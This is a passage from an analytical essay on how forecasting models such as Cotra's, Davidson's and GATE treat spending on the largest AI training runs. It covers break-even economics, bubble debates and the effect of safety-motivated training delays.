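Research on chips and algorithms also has diminishing returns. The growth rate of chip efficiency H, for example, is

θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where θ sets how productive research is. A positive φ means that further improvements get harder to find as chips get better. Both chips and algorithms also slow down as they approach physical or mathematical limits.

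Tasks are complements in the GATE model, so the ones that AI can't do hold back the rest of the economy. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Because the potential gains are so large, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world product. That is at least 50 times the capital expenditure of the five largest data center builders that year.

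Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to the value of human labor. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI owners would receive much of that under full automation. Reaching that point sooner is therefore worth a very large investment, even if AI earns little at first.

They then gave the model two more conservative assumptions. The first, the "R&D wedge", reduces the benefit of research to reflect that developers can't capture all of its value. Cutting that benefit tenfold barely affected initial investment. The second had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, initial investment fell from 24% of world product to about 15%, still around 30 times what the five builders spent.

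The wedge is a weak test of whether a private firm would invest as much as the planner. Epoch AI's documentation calls it conservative because it reduces the benefit to society as well as to the developer. But the wedge applies only to research, and the planner still receives the full benefit of buying more chips. In the break-even example, a firm that captured 100% of the gain instead of 5% could spend $11.5 trillion, close to half of GATE's optimum. Much of the gap between the optimum and what a firm would spend may therefore exist because the firm captures only a small share of the gain.

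GATE's optimum is also the total investment for the whole world rather than the budget for one run. In the middle estimate for 2026, the rental cost of the largest run equaled about 0.8% of the world's AI investment. The same share of GATE's $25 trillion is $190 billion, or 0.6% of American GDP in 2025. At that share, the largest run would stay below Cotra's ceiling even with investment on GATE's scale, though a planner who controlled all the world's computing might put a larger share into it.

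Epoch AI doesn't present these figures as forecasts. *GATE* (2025), its post announcing the model, calls an immediate investment of 20% of world output unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho say the same of the model's 23% world growth in 2027. According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE is most useful for qualitative patterns, and some surprising results may come from errors in the numerical optimization.

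GATE's omissions bias its results in both directions. It assumes no shortage of training data, no need for robots to do physical work, and no competition between firms. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth further. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation, heavy taxes or costly robotics, or may know something important that the model leaves out. They still think GATE is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and that current spending is too cautious to be a bubble.

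That is a reasonable conclusion about the value of AI to society if full automation is achievable, which GATE assumes. It is much less informative about what one company should pay for one training run.

### Reasons for a firm to spend less

Customers usually get most of the benefit of new technology. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) found that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the social return on technological advances from 1948 to 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports that innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, but competition eroded those profits by 20% a year, so they kept about 2.2% overall. In the break-even example, an initial 7% share eroding at that rate justifies spending about $270 billion, slightly less than the ceiling.

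Investors have overestimated before how much of the gains from innovation companies can keep. Nordhaus calculated that if internet and computer companies could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations, their value should have risen by $6 trillion in the late 1990s, which is close to the actual increase. If they kept the same share as companies had historically, the increase should have been only $400 billion.

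AI developers may do better than this average, because few companies can afford to compete with them. One commenter on Cotra's draft thought spending would grow extremely fast if AI services became monopolies. Otherwise, the commenter thought, the first $100 million run that failed to make a profit could end the growth. Cotra expected an outcome in between, most plausibly a market with a few large companies, as in cloud computing. Training runs have since cost several times $100 million, and investors have kept funding OpenAI despite its heavy losses.

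A rival that learns from a finished model can avoid much of the original cost. If copies halved the firm's profit every year, justified spending in the example would fall from $575 billion to about $73 billion. However, Anthropic's revenue shows that customers still pay a great deal for the best models even when cheaper ones are available.

If chips and algorithms together double what a dollar can do every 15 months, the same run costs 43% less after a year. A firm without rivals would gain from waiting unless the expected payoff was more than about 5.3 times the cost. With an expected payoff of $575 billion, it would spend at most $110 billion now. If there is a 50% chance that a rival succeeds within the year and takes the entire market, a payoff of about 1.4 times the cost is enough to justify spending now, and the firm would spend up to $420 billion.

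Break-even spending is the most a firm could pay without expecting a loss, but the firm would expect to earn more by spending less. In Cotra's model, the chance that a transformative model is affordable rises from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, while the affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by six or seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds between five and six percentage points on average, so returns diminish as spending grows.

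If a larger budget improves the odds at the same rate, and success is worth $5.75 trillion, the most profitable budget for the run is about $140 billion. Raising it to the $320 billion ceiling would cost another $180 billion and add only two percentage points to the odds of success, worth about $115 billion. The most profitable budget rises in proportion to the captured share. At 12% instead of 5%, it would be slightly above the ceiling.

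**Adjustment costs.** Buying a large number of chips quickly drives up their price, because factories take years to build. In GATE, the cost of hardware relative to its normal price is

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

where g is the amount of computing added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, a measures how quickly costs start to rise, and χ measures how steeply. With a at one year and χ at 3, doubling the world's stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, before replacing worn-out chips. Quadrupling it costs seven times the normal price. GATE's optimum already includes such costs, so they explain the gap with actual investment only if its default settings are too low.

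**Catastrophic risk.** The break-even formula treats failure as the loss of the investment and nothing more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, adds the possibility that the winner's system causes a global disaster. The winner's payoff is

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Here V is the value of the system, S is the second firm's market share, π is the probability that the system is aligned (does what people intend), D is the cost of a global catastrophe and I is the investment.

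If V is the $5.75 trillion from the example, the winner takes the whole market, and a catastrophe costs ten years of world product, then a one in 200 risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the payoff. A company wouldn't normally count that cost in full, since it can't lose more than it owns. It may also argue that if it held back, a rival would take the same risk. So it can be rational for each company to spend heavily even when everyone would be better off if none did, and high private spending doesn't show that it is good for society.

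### What AI investment has earned so far

AI revenue is growing fast but remains small next to investment. In mid-2026, The American Bazaar put Microsoft's AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. That is a little over a fifth of the capital expenditure Microsoft plans for 2026, though that spending also pays for other services and for equipment that will last several years.

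A fairer comparison spreads the cost of the equipment over its life. At Epoch AI's rate of 24% of the purchase price a year, the $560 billion that the five largest builders are putting into AI in 2026 costs about $134 billion a year before electricity and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, which is less than the annual cost of the equipment bought in 2026 alone. But other companies also earn money from AI, and revenue could soon catch up if it keeps growing.

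Economists at Deutsche Bank estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI would earn $345 billion from 2024 to 2029 and spend $488 billion on computing. That would leave it $143 billion short, according to Commercial Observer's *Data Centers Continue to Vacuum Up the Investment Dollars* (2026).

Companies that use AI report modest gains. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, executives attributed an average 1.8% increase in labor productivity in 2025 to AI investment and expected 3% in 2026. *Bubble Trouble?* (Banham, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 chief executives which found that only a quarter of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, but that survey dates from early 2025, before much more capable models came out.

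These numbers allow a very rough estimate of the share of AI's economic gains that developers capture as profit. A 3% productivity gain across the American economy would be worth almost $1 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue equals about 11% of that, though some of it comes from abroad. But both companies made operating losses in the third quarter, so they captured none of the gain as profit. Current results therefore don't support the example's 5% capture rate, although developers that are still expanding may earn more later.

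### Whether the boom is a bubble

Wachter and Wachter run the break-even calculation in reverse. They start with actual capital expenditure, assume that the last data center a company builds just breaks even, and calculate how productive AI has to become. Their projection that the five largest builders will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. This rise and possible further booms would add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

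This is a useful measure of what companies expect, but it can't show that they are right. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* also notes that the results depend on assumptions about market power and the likelihood of further booms. Not all businesses share these expectations. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds that companies with a positive view of AI accounted for all the growth in capital investment by American public companies since early 2024, while investment by the others fell slightly.

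Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, takes the opposite view from Potlogea and Ho, arguing that building ever larger systems must fail as a route to artificial general intelligence and that the data center bubble will burst. The technical part of this argument looks weak, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown since. The financial part could still be right, because developers of better models may still not earn enough to repay investors.

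Many economists are unsure whether AI will substantially raise growth in income per person over ten years. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* survey, 46% of the American panel agreed that it would, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, weighted by confidence. The European panel gave almost the same answers. Banham found that most financial industry experts were optimistic about data centers, though many expected a moderate, temporary correction and a few expected a crash like the one after the dot-com boom.

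Overvaluation can also bring lasting benefits. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models investors who are too optimistic about the return on AI. High valuations lead companies to build more data centers, which remain when prices fall. If companies have built enough by then, the extra capital shifts income toward people who save more, which lowers interest rates and makes it worthwhile to maintain the larger stock. Workers earn higher wages, while the investors bear the loss. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to its old path. During such a boom, a company could spend more on a training run than its true expected payoff would justify, whereas Cotra expected companies to underspend.

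## Spending as a fixed schedule or as a response to AI progress

Cotra's spending curve depends only on the year, even though a company will pay more for a training run if it expects the model to earn more. With a two-year doubling time and a sharp cap, the largest run of 2035 costs $32 billion, whether AI has taken over much of office work by then or has fallen short of expectations. Economists would call this spending exogenous, because the model fixes it in advance. It would be endogenous if the model derived it from other quantities, such as what AI can do or earn at the time.

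### What a fixed schedule misses

The better the results of one training run, the more revenue it brings in and the more willing investors are to pay for the next. The results depend partly on R, the amount of computation that a transformative model needs. Spending probably rises fast if R is low, because each new model comes noticeably closer to transforming the economy, and rises slowly or falls if R is high, because the same money buys less progress. Low requirements therefore tend to go with high spending, but Cotra uses the same spending curve for every value of R.

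An invented example shows how this can distort a forecast. The largest run costs $1 billion at the beginning of 2025, and two scenarios are equally likely:

- The requirement is low. A transformative model needs 1,000 times as much useful computation as the 2025 run, AI keeps impressing investors, and spending doubles every year.
- The requirement is high. A transformative model needs 100,000 times as much, AI disappoints, and spending doubles only every five years.

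In both scenarios, better chips and algorithms together double the effective compute a dollar buys every 15 months. A forecaster who uses one spending path for both scenarios might assume that spending grows at the average rate, doubling every 20 months.

| | Date if the requirement is low | Date if the requirement is high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending path | early 2032 | late 2036 | 4.7 years |
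| Spending that responds to AI progress | mid-2030 | mid-2041 | 11.1 years |

The average path makes the range of dates less than half as wide as it should be. It gives a date that is too late for the low requirement and one that is too early for the high requirement, and the average date is about a year and a half too early. Averaging the two scenarios' dollar amounts instead of their growth rates narrows the range further, to early 2031 through late 2034.

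Replacing the single spending path with a range of paths isn't enough either, because the model would also have to link spending to R. A range would answer the complaint about single values that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Marius Hobbhahn. But if the model drew spending and R independently, half of the draws in the example would combine fast spending with a high requirement or slow spending with a low one. Both combinations give a date in 2034, which neither scenario produces.

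### Davidson's spending rule

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to biological anchors at Open Philanthropy, in which spending depends partly on what AI can do. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, with small adjustments, but forecast AGI, defined as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* classifies the model as an endogenous growth model. World output in each time step determines how much capital, computation and automation are available in the next. The labor supply and ordinary productivity growth are still set outside the model.

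Davidson splits spending on the largest run into two factors:

spending on the run = world spending on computation × the run's share of world computation

The full draft, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains how each factor grows:

1. Until 2030, the cost of the largest run roughly follows Cotra's forecast. It rises from about $10 million for PaLM in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030. The world's computation grows only about fivefold in that time, so the run's share of it grows about 80-fold.
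2. After 2030, the share stays constant until governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic value. Davidson assumes that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organizations could adapt to it within a year.
3. After the wake-up, world spending on computation doubles about every three years, and the run's share of it doubles or triples every year.
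4. The share stops growing at about 10%, which is equivalent to using 30% of the world's computation for four months.
5. World spending on computation stops growing faster than the economy at 10% of world product. One run can therefore cost at most 1% of world product.

Automation also raises spending by making the economy grow faster. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

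Davidson's limit of 1% of world product is currently about $1.15 trillion, or 3.6 times Cotra's ceiling. He derives it from wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI did the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share of GDP on renting chips. He lowers this share to 10% because running AI has other costs and AI labor might be cheaper than human labor. The draft uses 30% in places, which would raise the limit to 3% of world product. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before spending reaches the limit.

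The three-year doubling time reflects how fast the world could make more chips if money were not a constraint. Davidson compares it with three other annual growth rates. The chipmaker TSMC's revenue grew 14% to 29%, munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45%, and doubling the number of chip factories in the time it takes to build one would mean growth of 14% to 35%. He settles on 22% and would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%.

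The growth rate of the run's share is less clear. Davidson's summary gives it as threefold a year but also as a continuous rate of 72%, which is about twofold a year. Total spending on the run therefore grows either 2.6-fold or 3.7-fold a year after the wake-up, depending on which figure is correct.

If the wake-up comes at the beginning of 2030, Davidson's median estimate is that the share can still grow about tenfold, which takes about three years at the slower rate. The largest run then costs about $80 billion in early 2033, five times as much as on Cotra's curve. After that, its cost doubles only every three years, reaching about $360 billion in 2040, twice Cotra's figure. The wake-up therefore raises spending most, relative to Cotra's curve, in the first few years.

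### How much the response changes the date

Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043. With the same distribution for the training requirement, Cotra's model gives 2053. The next table compares the two models' best-guess dates for three fixed requirements. Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson considers a lower bar than AGI, so the true difference is larger.

| Training requirement (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | Cotra | Davidson |
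|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

Only about two years of the difference come from faster growth in the share of world product spent on one run. About six come from AI that isn't yet AGI but already speeds up research on chips and algorithms and raises economic growth. Other features of the model push the date later. Most of those six years probably come from the faster research, because GDP growth that stays four percentage points higher for five years raises spending on a run by only about 22%.

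Davidson's spending rule is only partly a response to AI progress. Spending accelerates once AI can automate 6% of tasks, and the rule never reverses this change. If AI stalls before that point, spending doesn't accelerate, but if AI disappoints investors afterward, spending keeps rising anyway. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out companies' incentives to invest and calls its assumptions about investment "hacky".

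Davidson's switch to faster spending growth may also come too late. The cost of the largest known run grew about 3.3-fold a year between PaLM, which he put at $10 million, and Grok 4, estimated at $490 million. He expected only 2.1-fold a year before the wake-up, so spending already seems to be growing as he expected it to afterward. But he set the wake-up at the point when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which by his conversion would add about $3 trillion a year to world output. The 3% productivity gain that American executives expected from AI in 2026 would be worth less than $1 trillion. Investors therefore seem to have woken up before AI's measured effects came near the threshold, although the threshold depends on what AI could automate, and AI's abilities may be well ahead of its use.

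In Davidson's model, the link between spending and R is weaker than in the two-scenario example if training AGI takes far more effective compute than training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. AI then becomes profitable long before it becomes transformative, and spending can rise fast even when R is very high. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. In his simulations, he assumed a medium correlation between lower requirements and faster growth in investment.

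### Spending rules in later forecasts

Most later forecasts went back to a fixed schedule. Dean, whose compute forecast accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, starts from the supply of chips. Dean projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so that company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold. Each dollar also buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computation every year, so spending grows about 2.4-fold a year.

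| Leading company in *AI 2027* | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |

These figures have held up well so far. OpenAI's computing cost about $17 billion in 2025, going by its president's testimony, and the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so it is on course to pass $45 billion for the year. (Another table in the forecast puts computing costs lower, at $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026.)

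Dean warns that the projected costs and revenue, unlike the forecast of chip production, depend heavily on the scenario's very rapid AI progress. They follow a fixed schedule that assumes AI succeeds, so if AI had stalled in 2026, the $100 billion for 2027 would have stayed the same unless Dean wrote a new table.

In the forecast, AI's success also lowers the share of the budget that goes into training runs. Once AI systems do much of the research, the company has plenty of researchers but not enough computing for their experiments. Experiments go from 4% of its computing in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, and the company starts no large pre-training runs in 2027. A rule that ties spending on one run to AI's success would have to allow for this, since total computing could grow much faster than S.

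*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that the same group used to replace its *AI 2027* forecasts that December. The model takes the leading project's computing from a projection in which growth slows. The group says shortages of chips, investment, staff and energy could all cause such a slowdown. Computing and staff grow more slowly in the new projections than in the old ones, which delays by about a year the forecast arrival of AI that codes better than the best engineers.

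In this model AI speeds up software research but doesn't speed up chip design, chip production or the economy as a whole, so AI's success can't pay for more computing. The model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within three years. Eli Lifland, a coauthor, raises this to 60% by judgment, largely because the model leaves out hardware and economic automation. The choice of spending rule matters less here than in Cotra's model, since software accounts for most of the progress in most of the simulations.

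Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection of its compute. OpenAI presumably based that projection partly on the revenue it hopes for, so it too may assume that AI sells well. METR's simple 2026 model sets compute growth by calendar year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* extrapolates investment and lets readers change the numbers.

*GATE* is the only model covered here that derives investment entirely from what AI is worth, but it calculates what an ideal planner would spend and doesn't predict what companies will spend.

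| Model | What determines spending or computing | Effect of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | The year, up to a ceiling | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | A switch at 6% automation, and GDP | Can raise spending but not cut it |
| *GATE*, 2025 | The best plan for the whole world | Raises or lowers spending |
| Dean, 2025 | Chip supply and the leading company's share | None, but assumes success |
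| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's projection | None |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025 | A projected series with slowing growth | None |
| METR, 2026 | Growth rates set by year | None |

Some forecasters describe how spending would respond to AI progress but don't model it. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training computation would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects current trends to continue until 2030 but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

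### Whether the extra realism is worth it

A fixed schedule is easy to check and change. A reader who disagrees with Cotra about the doubling time can enter another and see the result. Davidson's rule needs a threshold for the wake-up, separate growth rates before and after it, and limits on both the run's share and world spending. Its feedback through GDP needs a model of the whole economy. Davidson describes the estimates behind it as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", so the additional detail makes the forecast more accurate only if those guesses are good.

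Cotra's track record doesn't show whether spending follows a fixed schedule or responds to AI progress, because Davidson deliberately followed her spending path until 2030 and the two rules' predictions have been nearly the same so far. The predictions differ mainly for the 2030s.

For the next two or three years, a fixed schedule is a good approximation even if spending responds to AI progress, because construction takes so long. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion data center will take four to five years to build, and that a large site in Abilene and a major upgrade to a chip factory each take about two. Developers have signed contracts for much of the computing they will use in that time, and Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts. Disappointing models in 2027 would probably affect spending most from 2029 onward.

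The case for treating spending as a response to AI progress is much stronger for the 2030s. In late 2026 investors were already funding Anthropic much more readily than OpenAI, which was losing far more money. A decade of such funding decisions could make spending many times higher in one scenario than in another. In the two-scenario example, the largest run of 2030 costs $32 billion if AI succeeds and $2 billion if it disappoints.

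A forecaster can include most of this without modeling the economy, by giving low values of R a fast spending curve and high values a slow one, as in the example. This adds only a few numbers to Cotra's spreadsheet, and readers can still change each of them.

### Delays for safety

Success can also reduce spending if a developer starts to think its models are becoming dangerous. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

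Six weeks is short even at the present pace of growth. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, it grows by about 16% in six weeks. If every developer waited that long, the cost would be about 13% below its previous path at any given date. But S measures the largest run by any developer, so a delay at Anthropic has no effect on it if a competitor's run is larger.

The delay also doesn't save much money. Anthropic still has to pay for the computing it has reserved, and it can use the chips to serve customers and continue smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A long release pause could reduce later spending more than the training delay does,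 because Anthropic would lose revenue from customers who can't use the new models.

Longer delays in spending would matter more, but they would delay affordable computation by less than their own length. If the whole spending curve is delayed by a year while chips and algorithms keep improving, affordable computation is delayed by about four and a half months at Cotra's growth rate, or about eight months if spending grows 3.5-fold a year. A pause that also stopped research on algorithms would cause a longer delay.

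Davidson's probabilities explicitly exclude an unusually large effort to slow down because of catastrophic risk. Such an effort is most likely when AI is improving fast, so it would offset some of the extra spending that follows success. In the two-scenario example, a two-year freeze on spending growth in the successful scenario would move the date from mid-2030 to late 2031.
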